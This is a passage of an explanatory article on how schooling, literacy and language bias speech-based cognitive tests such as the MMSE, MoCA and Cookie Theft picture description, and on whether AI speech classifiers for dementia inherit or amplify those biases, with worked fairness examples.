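# Education and Language Bias in Speech-Based Cognitive Tests, and Whether AI Classifiers Inherit It

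## How speech is used to test cognition, and what counts as bias

Tests for dementia consist largely of talking. A doctor or psychologist asks someone to describe a picture, name objects, list animals or retell a story, and checks the answers for signs of cognitive impairment, a loss of memory, language or reasoning beyond normal ageing. Cognitive impairment includes dementia and mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that does not yet seriously disturb daily life. Healthy people tend to score lower on these tests if they have little schooling or if they take them in a second language or an unfamiliar culture.

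Researchers and companies now train AI classifiers on recordings of the same tasks. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a new recording to a group such as healthy, MCI or dementia. If the older tests misjudge certain healthy people, a classifier may misjudge them too, perhaps more often. But it might do better, because it can use signs in the voice that examiners don't score.

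### The spoken tasks

In picture description, a person says aloud everything happening in a drawing, usually for one to three minutes. The standard drawing is the Cookie Theft picture, from an American test battery for language disorders. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2025) counted nine classifier studies that used picture description, seven of them with this picture. According to *Linguistic Markers in Spontaneous Speech* (Segkouli, Gkioka and colleagues, 2025), the picture's designers chose a scene whose vocabulary people learn early in life. The picture stays in view, so the speaker needs little memory to describe it. People with Alzheimer's disease often describe it in grammatical sentences that convey little, with pronouns that refer to nothing in particular. Researchers measure this with idea density, roughly the share of words that carry meaning.

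In verbal fluency tests, people name as many members of a category, such as animals, as they can in a set time, often one minute (category fluency), or as many words as they can that start with a given letter (letter fluency). Naming animals requires searching one's knowledge of what words mean, which Alzheimer's disease tends to damage early. Segkouli and colleagues describe research in which category fluency fell faster in people with deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, than in people without them, while letter fluency held steady. A widening gap between the two scores was associated with later MCI or dementia. Another review, *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* (2026), describes a long-term study in which healthy people who later developed MCI had worse fluency scores than those who stayed well.

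Naming tests ask people to name pictures of single objects. The neuroscientist Adolfo García, quoted in *Scientists Discover a Speech Trait That Can Foreshadow Cognitive Decline* (Cassella, 2026), describes two patterns as typical of Alzheimer's disease. One is semantic errors, in which the person says a related word instead of the right one, and the other is a growing use of common, generic terms. García co-founded a company that makes a speech-testing app. Occasionally having a word stuck on the tip of the tongue is a normal part of ageing.

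Story recall tests verbal episodic memory, the ability to remember something recently heard (Kim, Nevler and colleagues, 2025, *Automated analysis of story recall tasks produced by AD and MCI patients*). The person hears a short story and retells it immediately, then often again after a delay. When reading aloud, the person doesn't have to find or remember the words, so the task mostly measures how the speech sounds, in its pace, pauses and articulation. It also depends on the person being able to read comfortably.

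Researchers disagree about which of these signs matters most. Cassella describes an automated analysis of more than 1,000 older adults in which the diversity and specificity of vocabulary tracked cognition most closely, and a 2024 study in which talking speed was a better indicator than trouble finding words. Either sign can bias a test by reflecting a person's history instead of disease, because schooling builds a wide vocabulary and speaking a second language slows most people down.

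### From recording to verdict

Ashish and Turner (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, analysed data from 7,268 people who had taken part from home in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large American research programme. Each participant took a smartphone test called Storyteller. They heard two short stories and retold each straight away, did a fluency task as a distraction, and then retold the first story again.

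*Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (König, Tröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 736 people in Spain, Scotland, Germany and Sweden, most of them through an automated phone call in which software gave the instructions for a word-learning task and an animal fluency task. *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* (Colonel, Becker and colleagues, 2025) recorded ordinary visits to the doctor, without setting a task.

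Systems that use words first transcribe the recording automatically. Software then computes features, which are numbers that summarise the speech, from the sound and any transcript. Acoustic features describe pitch, loudness, pauses, voice quality and rhythm, while linguistic features describe the words and sentences. Storyteller's most important feature is a score for how similar the retelling is to the original story. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *u* and *v*, as *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), on a scale from 0 to 100. On the delayed retelling, people who reported no diagnosis averaged 62.5 and people who reported one averaged 47.9. The standard deviations were about 15 and 19, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Storyteller's other features are word count, idea density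 and words per second. König and colleagues' tool combines 70 features into a single score.

Every training recording has a label, the diagnosis that the classifier learns to reproduce. Ashish and Turner's label was the participant's own answer to whether a health professional had ever told them they had MCI or a memory problem, Alzheimer's disease, or dementia; 574 people (7.9%) said yes. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a sum *z*, and converts *z* to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Training finds the weights that best fit the labels. The full version used the speech features, age, gender, race, education and answers to questions about the person's memory. Ashish and Turner trained it on three quarters of the participants and tested it on the other 1,817.

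Turning a probability into a yes-or-no result requires a threshold. Ashish and Turner chose the one that gave the best balance of errors in the training data, so the program flagged anyone whose estimated probability of a diagnosis was at least 6.6%. In the test group, it flagged 125 of the 143 people with a reported diagnosis and about 425 of the 1,674 without one. More than three quarters of the people it flagged had therefore reported no diagnosis. This is normal for screening, where most of the people tested are healthy, so any group with a higher rate of false alarms will have a large number of them.

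### How far the tools had reached by late 2026

Drug trials had adopted speech testing more than clinics had. König and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes their tool, write that multiple Alzheimer's trials use it to pre-screen volunteers for MCI. In *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely*, Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026) draw on experience in seven countries and describe limited clinical uptake and too little clinical validation. They also describe a lack of norms, the reference scores from healthy people that let a clinician interpret a result. They knew of no large-scale study of speech testing in public health.

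Speech-based tests in Britain's National Health Service were at the stage of small trials. ISRCTN's register entry *Can a speech-based tool improve early detection of memory problems* (2026) describes a trial of PuntoTest, a ten-minute tablet test, which was due to start enrolling about 150 people in London in September 2026. The Health Research Authority's *MemoryTELL* entry describes a pilot of a speech app with 60 people referred to a memory clinic.

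Some companies already offer speech software for assessing cognition. Canary Speech says its software listens during a medical appointment and returns a result for mild cognitive impairment after 40 seconds of the patient's voice. Aural Analytics announced in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration had registered its speech software as a cognitive assessment aid. Registration puts a product on the agency's list and requires much less than clearance or approval.

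### Measuring errors, and comparing them between groups

At a given threshold, a classifier's sensitivity is the share of impaired people it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In Ashish and Turner's test group, sensitivity was 87% and the false positive rate was 25%, assuming the reported diagnoses are correct.

A third measure, the AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ashish and Turner's full model reached 0.875, and the five speech features alone reached 0.751. AUC can fall when the recordings change. *SpeechDETECT* (2026), a classifier that uses only acoustic features, scored 0.80 on the widely used DementiaBank recordings and 0.70 on a more varied collection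 of clips no longer than 30 seconds.

AUC is a poor measure of bias. If a classifier adds the same amount to the risk score of everyone with little schooling, healthy or not, the ranking within that group stays the same and so does the group's AUC, but many more of its healthy members score above the threshold. Ashish and Turner's AUC barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.873, when they removed race from the model. This shows that the model could be about as accurate overall without race, but it is weak evidence of fairness, because only error rates for each group can show whether false alarms fell evenly.

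Research on fairness in machine learning has two standards for such a comparison. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity across groups, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The table shows invented results for a classifier tested on 100 healthy and 100 impaired people from each of three groups.

| Group (invented numbers) | Healthy people wrongly flagged, of 100 | Impaired people correctly flagged, of 100 |
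| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers, long schooling | 10 | 80 |
| Native speakers, little schooling | 30 | 80 |
| Second-language speakers | 10 | 55 |

Between the two groups of native speakers, the classifier meets equal opportunity because it detects illness equally often in both, but it fails equalized odds because it falsely flags healthy people with little schooling three times as often as healthy people with more. Healthy second-language speakers get no more false alarms than anyone else, but the classifier misses nearly half of the patients in this group, so it fails both standards. Equal opportunity alone therefore does little to protect the people whom dementia tests have most often misjudged, because they are healthy and the standard only compares results for people who are ill.

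### Real differences and biased measurements

A gap between groups in average scores, or in how many people a test flags, does not by itself show bias. Suppose 5% of people with long schooling and 10% of people with little schooling are impaired. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups will flag 13.5% of the first group and 17% of the second. The test satisfies equalized odds, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in how common impairment is. Equalizing the flag rates would mean missing more patients with little schooling or raising more false alarms among people with long schooling.

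Measurement bias occurs when equally healthy people get different scores. It usually arises because impairment is a decline, while a single test can only measure a person's current level. On the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point paper test, clinicians commonly read a score below about 24 as a sign of impairment. A retired farm worker who would have scored 23 at any time in adult life falls below that cutoff without having declined, while a retired lawyer who has dropped from 30 to 26 passes but may well be ill. Some norms take schooling into account to correct for this, but that approach is disputed.

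To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence about a person's cognition that does not come from the test itself. They can ask how the person manages daily life, or follow them for years. Biological markers are also independent of the test, but they measure something slightly different from cognition. König and colleagues compared their speech score with spinal fluid levels of amyloid and tau, another Alzheimer's protein. The AUC for identifying people with abnormal levels ranged from 0.56, close to guessing, to 0.82. Some of that spread must come from the tool, but some comes from the disease, because people can have amyloid while their thinking is still normal.

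### Four routes into a classifier

Bias can come from the task itself. Saunders and colleagues warn that literacy affects performance on cognitive and reading tasks, and report that this often skews analyses of speech in Colombia. If a healthy person gives a short, plain description because nobody taught them to describe pictures for an examiner, even a flawless classifier will have only that description to work from. The signs of disease may also depend on schooling. Segkouli and colleagues describe a study in which people with amyloid used fewer specific words, and the effect was clearest among the highly educated. A classifier that relies on such words could work much better for graduates than for everyone else.

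Bias can also enter, less visibly, through the diagnostic labels used to train a classifier. Ashish and Turner point out that people with poor access to health care may be impaired but undiagnosed, in which case the training data label them as healthy. In their own model, White participants had 1.78 times the odds of reporting a diagnosis when age, education, memory complaints and speech scores were held equal. Unequal access to doctors could explain this difference, though other explanations are possible. Labels also depend on who assigns them. In König and colleagues' Spanish cohort, an impaired score meant 1.5 standard deviations below norms adjusted for age and education. In the Swedish cohort, specialists made a joint judgement that took the patient's earlier ability into account, and in the Scottish cohort, participants reported their own diagnosis. Faulty labels also distort fairness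 measures, because sensitivity and false positive rates are calculated as if the labels were correct, so a classifier that exactly reproduces biased diagnoses can fully satisfy equalized odds.

The make-up of the training sample can also bias a classifier. A speech study at Hackensack Meridian Health, in the United States, excludes people whose "heavy accents" would interfere with the voice analysis, and the Scottish cohort required at least seven years of formal education. Other people are missing from samples even though no rule excludes them. Of the 12,075 people who joined the cohort that Ashish and Turner used, 4,267 had no Storyteller measures from the start of the study, and the people left out of the analysis differed in race and education from those kept in it. A classifier has little basis for judging kinds of people who were rare in its training data. In Taiwan, Saunders and colleagues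 found that models trained on small sets of Mandarin recordings produced many false positives in the wider population. If the patients in a sample have less schooling than the healthy volunteers, schooling becomes a confound, a trait that differs between the groups and that the classifier can mistake for a sign of the disease. This is a concern with the Pitt recordings, on which much of the field has trained its models.

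The last source of bias is the software that processes the speech. The usual measure of an automatic transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a healthy woman with a strong accent lists 18 animals and the software recognises 13, her fluency score is 13, although an examiner in the room would have written down 18. Saunders and colleagues add that speech recognition remains incompletely developed for languages such as Taiwanese and Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. König and colleagues tuned their software separately for each language and standardised scores within each language group. That removes average differences between, say, Swedish and Spanish, but it doesn't help an immigrant who takes the Swedish test in halting Swedish. Acoustic features don't depend on a transcript, but some of them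 pick up the room and the microphone as well as the speaker.

### Inheriting and amplifying

A classifier inherits a test's bias if it errs more often on the same groups as the test does. It amplifies the bias if its gap in error rates between groups is wider than the test's gap in the same people. Suppose the MMSE wrongly flags 10% of healthy people with long schooling and 25% of healthy people with little schooling, a gap of 15 percentage points. A classifier that wrongly flags 8% and 18% of those same people has inherited the bias but reduced it to 10 points. If the classifier's rates were 8% and 30%, the gap would be 22 points, and it would have amplified the bias.

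The phrase "in the same people" is the most important part of that definition. If the 15 points came from villagers in one country and the 22 points from clinic volunteers in another, the difference could be due to their ages, their health or how each study defined "little schooling". A developer who lowers the decision threshold to catch more patients will usually raise false alarms in every group and may widen the gap, so a fair comparison sets the test and the classifier to a similar sensitivity. A classifier can also create a gap where the test had none, for example when software misrecognizes speech in an accent that a human examiner understands easily.

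Few studies collect the data such a comparison needs. The PuntoTest trial comes close. Every participant takes the speech test and has a recent score on a standard paper test, the Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination, and the investigators plan to compare results by education. But the trial will have only about 150 participants, all with enough English to complete the tests, and healthy controls must score at least 27 on the MMSE. This excludes a healthy volunteer with little schooling who scores 25, so the trial's estimate of false alarms will leave out some of the people most likely to be wrongly flagged.

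## The Mini-Mental State Examination and the dispute over adjusting for education

The PuntoTest investigators use the MMSE to decide which volunteers count as healthy. But schooling has a large effect on MMSE scores, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether to correct for it. The dispute matters for speech classifiers because some are trained with MMSE scores as labels, and because anyone using a test on which schooling helps faces the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed patients.

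### The items that depend on schooling

In the MMSE, an examiner asks for the date and the place (10 points), names three objects for the person to repeat (3) and asks for them again a few minutes later (3). In between, the person starts at 100 and subtracts 7 five times, a task called serial sevens, or spells "world" backwards (5). The remaining nine points come from naming a pencil and a watch, repeating a phrase, carrying out a three-step instruction, obeying a written command, writing a sentence and copying a drawing.

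Serial sevens, reading, writing and copying account for 8 of the test's 30 points. Someone who never learned these skills can score 22, below the usual cutoff of 24, even with a perfect memory. Naugle and Kawczak (1989), in *Limitations of the Mini-Mental State Examination*, describe a statistical analysis in which two underlying factors explained 66% of the variation in scores. One was recent memory, and the other, which the analysts called educational, consisted of reading, writing and serial sevens.

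Data from China fit this division. In *Characteristics of decline in cognition and locomotion among the elderly*, the gap between college-educated and illiterate people was widest on calculation, while schooling made little difference to recall of the three words. *The influence of education on performance of adults*, a paper on a clock-drawing test, describes MMSE results in which people with dementia had a 90% error rate on calculation, copying and reading, as did people without dementia who had never been to school. A wrong answer on these items is therefore almost no evidence of dementia in someone who never went to school.

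The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a harder 30-point test, designed to detect MCI. In *Examining the Effects of Formal Education Level on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, White, Barber and colleagues (2022) examined which of its items are sensitive to schooling, using healthy older Americans without raised levels of brain amyloid. They found four such items, worth 7 points in total: copying a cube, serial subtraction, abstraction (saying what two things have in common) and letter fluency, which earns one point for producing at least 11 words that begin with F. They had expected the first three but not letter fluency, which is also a standard speech task.

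### False alarms on a hospital ward

The classic study *Limits of the 'Mini-Mental State' as a screening test for dementia* (Anthony, LeResche and colleagues, 1982) compared patients' MMSE results on a general medical ward with a psychiatrist's standardized diagnosis of dementia or delirium (acute confusion, which is common in hospitals). The test identified 87% of the impaired patients and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. All the patients it wrongly flagged had less than nine years of education.

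The 18% is an average of two very different rates. Naugle and Kawczak report that the MMSE wrongly flagged 36.7% of unimpaired patients with eight years of schooling or less, but none of those with more schooling. Many of the misclassified patients were also 60 or older, so age probably accounts for some of the difference. Memory is also hard to test on a ward of sick patients.

*Population-based norms for the Mini-Mental State Examination by age and educational level* (Crum, Anthony and colleagues, 1993) reported scores from a much larger sample outside hospitals: 18,056 adults from household surveys in and around five American cities. The median score was 29 for people with at least nine years of schooling, 26 for those with five to eight years and 22 for those with four years or fewer. With a cutoff of 24, more than half of the last group would count as impaired.

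These medians alone do not measure bias, because the surveys sampled the whole population, including people with dementia, and Americans with very little schooling in the early 1980s tended to be old. Crum and colleagues wrote that the cause of the variation was not yet known. Clinicians adopted the figures anyway. According to Strokengine's *Mini Mental State Examination (MMSE)*, the test has come with the 1993 table ever since, so examiners can compare a patient with others of the same age and schooling.

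Other countries set separate cutoffs for different levels of education. Kochhann, Varela and colleagues (2010), in *The Mini Mental State Examination*, derived theirs from 162 dementia patients and 806 healthy people in southern Brazil: 21 for illiterate people, 22 for those with little education, 23 for the middle group and 24 for the most educated. *The Functional Profile, Depressive Symptomatology, and Quality of Life of Older People* gives Portuguese cutoffs that cover a much wider range. A person with no schooling counts as impaired at 15 or below, and a person with at least 12 years at 27 or below. An illiterate person who scores 18 would therefore count as impaired in southern Brazil but not in Portugal, while a graduate who scores 26 would count as impaired only in Portugal. The two sets of cutoffs differ in how much they adjust for schooling and in which errors they make more likely.

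### One cutoff, two kinds of error

An invented example shows why a single cutoff misjudges people in both directions. Suppose healthy people average 26 on the MMSE if they have little schooling and 28.5 if they have much, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 2 in each group. Patients average 20 with little schooling and 23 with much, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of a group below a cutoff depends only on how many standard deviations separate the cutoff from the group's average. A cutoff of 24 is one standard deviation below the average for healthy people with little schooling, so it flags about 16% of them. It is 2.25 standard deviations below the average for healthy people with much schooling, so it flags about 1% of them.

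| Group (invented numbers) | Cutoff | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Patients caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little schooling | 24 | 16% | 91% |
| Much schooling | 24 | 1% | 63% |
| Little schooling, lower cutoff | 21.5 | 1% | 69% |
| Much schooling, higher cutoff | 26.5 | 16% | 88% |

At the common cutoff, most false alarms occur among people with little schooling, and the test tends to miss patients with a lot of schooling. Lowering the cutoff to 21.5 for people with little schooling reduces their false-alarm rate to 1%, but it also reduces the share of patients caught from 91% to 69%. Among 1,000 such people, 50 of them ill, about 139 fewer healthy people would get a false alarm and about 11 more patients would be missed. Raising the cutoff for people with a lot of schooling catches more patients but causes more false alarms.

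Naugle and Kawczak describe a patient the MMSE missed, a 69-year-old lawyer with 18 years of education who came to their clinic with worsening forgetfulness after a cardiac arrest. A full examination found that he could recall almost nothing after a delay and had great trouble producing words, yet he scored 27 on the MMSE. The test can also miss people with less schooling. A retired steelworker who had left school after the eleventh grade scored 26 despite a marked memory deficit.

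*The mini-mental state examination score and the clinical diagnosis of dementia* (1994) found that a cutoff of 24 caught only 63% of dementia cases and wrongly flagged 4% of people without dementia. It recommended a cutoff of 26 or 27 for people with symptoms when the aim is to miss few cases. But in one set of results for highly educated people, cited in *Review of brief cognitive tests for patients with suspected dementia*, a cutoff of 27 still missed 31% of cases and wrongly flagged 22% of people without dementia. When healthy people score close to the maximum, it is hard to tell them apart from patients in the early stages.

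### MoCA's extra point

The MoCA's designers included a correction for education from the start. Nasreddine, Phillips and colleagues (2005), in *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, MoCA*, tested 94 people with MCI, 93 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 90 healthy volunteers in and around Montreal. People with 12 years of education or less tended to do worse, so the team added one point to their totals. Using a score below 26 to indicate impairment, the MoCA correctly identified 90% of the people with MCI and misclassified 13% of the healthy volunteers as impaired. The MMSE, with the same cutoff, identified only 18% of the MCI group.

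Adding one point is a blunt correction, because someone who left school at 18 gets the same point as someone who left at 8. The healthy volunteers in Montreal averaged 13.3 years of schooling, so few of them can have had very little. The people with Alzheimer's disease averaged only 10 years, so some of their lower scores may have been due to less schooling. This concern doesn't apply to the comparison between MCI and healthy ageing, because those groups had similar schooling.

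White and colleagues tested the correction on 1,326 people whom specialists had judged cognitively healthy after thorough examinations. Even with the extra point, the MoCA flagged 45.3% of those with 12 years of schooling or less as impaired, against 32.8% of those with more. With age, sex, depression, high blood pressure and other factors held equal, the less educated group had 1.78 times the odds of being wrongly flagged. The cutoff was plainly too high for both groups, but the problem was worse among people with less schooling.

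White and colleagues then tried leaving out the four schooling-sensitive items. With a new cutoff, the shorter test flagged 36.7% of the less educated group and 35% of the more educated group, which almost closed the gap, and it detected 80.2% of people with MCI. But the shorter test kept the extra point. Without the point, its results resembled those of the standard test, so dropping the items was not enough by itself. The team also chose the items and checked the new score on largely the same people, which tends to make a method look better than it is. And very few people with only primary schooling join American research cohorts of this kind, one of which required at least six years of education.

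*The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study* (Muller, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of ages. Its 2,637 participants belonged to a long-running community study in Massachusetts and reported little or no decline in daily life. With the extra point already added, people with a high school education or less averaged 22.8 and college graduates averaged 25.4. Among people in their sixties, the gap was nearly as wide, with averages of 22.3 and 24.6. If those scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 26 would flag roughly 80% of the less educated group and 60% of the college graduates.

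Some of these participants may have had unnoticed early disease, and others may have been tired, because they took the MoCA during a four-to-five-hour health examination. Of the 47 people who scored below 18, researchers had given 10 fuller tests and judged them unimpaired, while the other 37 were still awaiting follow-up. Even so, undetected disease could hardly explain why healthy graduates under 40 averaged only 26.3, almost exactly at the cutoff.

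A one-point correction looks far too small for people with little schooling. *Cognitive Assessment Tools for Screening Older Adults With Low Levels of Education* describes a study of Spanish speakers in the United States in which people with less than six years of schooling needed three or four extra points. That estimate is uncertain because the study had only 50 participants, six of them healthy. But the Peruvian norms in *Normative data of the Spanish version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA)* are consistent with a large correction. Older adults in the middle of that reference sample scored 19 or 20, at least six points below the original cutoff, and years of education strongly predicted the scores.

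A larger correction would also make the test miss more patients, and even one point can have a substantial effect. *Correcting the MoCA for education* (Gagnon et al., 2013) compared 64 patients who had dementia or MCI with 37 healthy controls. Adding one point lowered the share of patients detected from 80% to 69% and the false alarm rate from 11% to 8%. The test missed seven more patients and cleared one more healthy person. The balance would be different in a doctor's waiting room, where healthy people far outnumber impaired ones. Among 1,000 older people, 50 of them impaired, the same percentages would mean five or six more missed patients and about 26 fewer false alarms. The estimate of 26 is uncertain, though, because it is based on a change in one control's result.

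### How much of the gap comes from unfair items

Adjusting scores for education makes most sense if the test is unfair to people with little schooling, rather than correctly measuring a lower level of cognition. Psychologists look for unfair questions by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). *The effect of missing data and imputation on the detection of bias* defines an item as showing DIF if it is easier or harder for one group after controlling for underlying ability.

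Many of these methods model the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker performers. The model estimates ability from all the answers together. If an item is fair, the same *a* and *b* fit every group. Suppose that *a* is 1 and that spelling "world" backwards has a difficulty of −2 for people with long schooling and −1 for people with little. At the same ability of 0, a person with long schooling would have an 88% chance of getting it right and a person with little schooling a 73% chance, which is DIF. If the less educated group had lower values of *θ*, its members would also make more mistakes, but that alone would not be DIF.

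Researchers fitted a model of this kind to the MMSE answers of 8,556 people from the same survey programme that supplied the 1993 norms. People with little education found several items harder than their overall ability predicted, including the first subtraction, spelling backwards, repeating the phrase, writing a sentence, naming the season and copying the design. But ignoring these effects exaggerated the difference in cognition between the high- and low-education groups by only about 1.6%, or about a twentieth of a point if the true gap were 3 points. The same analysis attributed 95% of the apparent difference between men and women to DIF, so the method could detect a large effect. The researchers concluded that their results did not support adjusting total scores to remove the education gap.

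This is good evidence that a few unfair questions don't explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects the whole test. Schooling may raise scores on nearly every item by teaching people to concentrate on arbitrary tasks, guess when unsure and take an examiner's questions seriously. Because the model has no outside measure of ability, it would count this advantage as higher ability and detect little DIF. The results also depend on the method used. Borsboom (2006), commenting on several DIF analyses of the MMSE, noted that they agreed on only 9 of its 21 items.

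Adding up points is also a problem in itself. Crane, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive data harmonization in the ADRC Network and beyond*, argue that it is implausible to treat all items as interchangeable and equally important, as simple totals do. A person can score 25 by failing all of serial sevens, or by forgetting the three words and missing two of the questions about the date. Only the second pattern points clearly towards Alzheimer's disease.

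### The case against adjusting

Fillenbaum, Hughes and colleagues gave the MMSE to a random community sample of 1,681 people aged 60 and over. Scores varied with education, age and race, but not with the aspects of physical and mental health the team examined. The team recommended adjusting scores, particularly for education, because otherwise clinicians would overestimate how many people were impaired.

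Opponents of adjustment reply that low education is itself a risk factor for dementia, so some of the score difference it removes may be caused by disease. Early evidence was mixed. *Cognitive Decline in Adulthood*, an 11.5-year follow-up of 1,488 people in the Baltimore area, cited two studies that linked less schooling to dementia and several that found no link. Later evidence has favoured a link, and the Lancet Commission on dementia's 2024 report listed less education among 14 risk factors that societies could in principle change. This evidence is somewhat circular, because doctors diagnose dementia partly with the tests in dispute, but few researchers now think the link is wholly an artefact.

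If the link is real, norms can conceal it, because the more undiagnosed dementia there is in a community, the worse a new patient must score to stand out. In the earlier invented example, a cutoff 2.25 standard deviations below the healthy average caught 69% of patients with little schooling. If 10% of the supposedly healthy reference group have undiagnosed dementia and score like the other patients, the group's average falls from 26 to 25.4 and its standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.8. The same rule then puts the cutoff near 19 instead of 21.5 and catches only about 39% of patients.

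A second argument concerns cognitive reserve, the idea that education and mentally demanding work help people keep functioning despite damage to the brain. Crane and colleagues use the broader term resilience for the brain's capacity to maintain cognition and function with ageing and disease. Of two people with the same damage, the one with more reserve finds other ways to do a task and scores well for longer. By the time that person fails a test, the disease may be far advanced.

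Cognitive reserve supports arguments both for and against adjusting, though it is sometimes cited only as a reason not to. It suggests that a lawyer who scores 26 needs closer attention than a farm worker with the same score, which supports a higher cutoff for the lawyer. It also implies that the farm worker may become impaired with relatively little damage. If he scores 21 and can no longer manage his money or find his way home, he needs help as much as anyone, and a norm under which 21 is acceptable for his schooling will delay it.

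White and colleagues' data provide one biological check on the claim that extra false alarms are really early disease. Raised brain amyloid was about as common among their less educated healthy participants (17%) as among the more educated (21%), so hidden Alzheimer's disease is unlikely to explain the gap in that sample. Vascular damage is harder to dismiss, because 56% of the less educated group had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 41% of the others. However, the gap remained after the team accounted for this.

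On balance, the evidence favours some adjustment for education when the score decides who receives a diagnosis, because unadjusted cutoffs produce so many false positives among people with the least schooling. The evidence that an adjusted score measures only disease is much weaker. It would be a mistake to adjust scores for schooling when studying whether poor schooling causes dementia, because the adjustment would remove the effect being studied.

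### Years in school and what people learned there

Both sides of this dispute usually measure education in years, although the quality of a year of school has varied widely from place to place. Many older Black Americans attended segregated schools with shorter terms, fewer teachers and less money than schools for white children. In *Reading Level Attenuates Differences in Neuropsychological Test Performance Between African American and White Elders* (2002), the neuropsychologist Jennifer Manly and colleagues compared Black and white older people in New York who had the same number of years of schooling and no dementia. The Black participants scored lower on tests of word learning, abstract reasoning, fluency and other abilities.

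Manly and colleagues then adjusted the scores for how well each person could read words aloud, a rough measure of what the person had learned. Most of the differences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, though differences in category fluency and on one drawing measure remained. Matching people on years of schooling had therefore left a large educational difference in place, which a researcher who saw only the first comparison might have attributed to race. People with early Alzheimer's disease also tend to keep their ability to read words aloud, so it gives clinicians some idea of a patient's earlier ability, which they need to judge decline.

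It is not a perfect substitute. *Health literacy and performance on the Mini-Mental State Examination* studied people aged 65 and over who had newly joined Medicare managed-care plans in four American cities. Those who had more trouble reading and using health information scored lower on the MMSE, even on parts that require no reading, such as delayed recall. The paper attributes the lower scores only partly to test bias and warns that adjusting for literacy could mask true differences in cognition. The warning is fair for this measure, because understanding medical instructions is harder than pronouncing single words and may itself decline with disease. But the lower delayed recall scores don't show that illness caused the differences, since school also gives people years of practice at memorizing.

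### The football settlement

A legal settlement between the US National Football League and its retired players showed how adjusting test scores can affect who is paid. The league agreed to compensate former players with dementia and certain other brain conditions, and payments began in 2017. Players claiming for dementia had to take a series of cognitive tests, and examiners compared their scores with norms. Many examiners used norms that adjusted for race as well as age, sex and education. Neuropsychologists had developed such norms largely to avoid diagnosing healthy Black patients as impaired.

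In a compensation scheme, that protection worked against the people it was meant for. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10, the norms put the average at 50 for white men and 45 for Black men, and a claim requires a score at least 1.5 standard deviations below average. A white player qualifies at 35 or below and a Black player at 30 or below, so if each scores 33, only the white player is paid. These numbers are invented, but two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020, saying that the league had rejected their claims and that white players with the same raw scores would have qualified.

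The league said in 2021 that it would stop using race-based norms in the settlement, and a federal judge approved a revised scoring method in 2022. That August, the Associated Press reported that hundreds of Black retirees whose claims had failed now qualified after their existing test results were rescored. The norms had used race as a crude stand-in for schooling, income and other circumstances they did not measure, so a Black player with an excellent education had to show a greater loss than a white player with a poor one. Adjusting for years of schooling is easier to defend, because schooling directly teaches some of the skills that the tests require. But it also lowers the cutoff for people with little schooling, so one who is really ill must decline further before the score counts as impaired.

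## Picture description by people with little schooling or another culture

Describing a picture aloud involves no subtraction, reading or writing, the skills that cause much of the trouble people with little schooling have on the MMSE. Even so, healthy people with little schooling tend to say less about a picture than other healthy people do, and several of the differences in their descriptions are also signs of dementia.

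### The kitchen scene and how researchers score it

The Cookie Theft picture is a black-and-white line drawing from 1972. According to *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description*, it shows a mother absentmindedly drying dishes at a kitchen sink while water overflows onto the floor. Behind her, her son stands on a wobbly stool and steals cookies from a jar while his sister holds out her hand for one. In the version of the task in *Protocol for detection and monitoring of post-stroke cognitive impairment*, the examiner says, "Tell me everything you see happening in this picture," and asks for as many details as possible.

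The simplest way to score a description is to count information units, which are details such as "boy", "kitchen" or "taking cookies". In *Revisiting the Cookie Theft Picture for Cognitive Impairment*, Shafiyan, Fraser and colleagues use a list of 22. Dividing the number of units by the number of words gives the information density, so a person who mentions 14 of the 22 in 100 words scores 0.14.

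Other scores measure whether the speaker conveyed the main ideas. In *Establishing Norm of Connected Speech Measures for Descriptive Discourses in Cantonese‐Speaking Adults*, Kong, Cheung and Wong (2025) give three points for a main idea that is accurate and complete, two if it is accurate but incomplete, one if it is inaccurate and none if it is missing. Coherence scores measure how well the statements fit together. "He's going to fall" is a local coherence error if the speaker hasn't made clear who "he" is. A remark about the speaker's own kitchen is a global coherence error, because it leaves the topic of the picture.

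Content scores depend on a list of what a good description contains. Kong and colleagues built their list from what healthy volunteers said. An idea had to come up in at least 20% of the volunteers' descriptions to supply information units, and in at least 60% to count as a main idea. This is sensible for people who resemble the volunteers, but someone from elsewhere who notices other things gets no credit for them, however accurate the description is.

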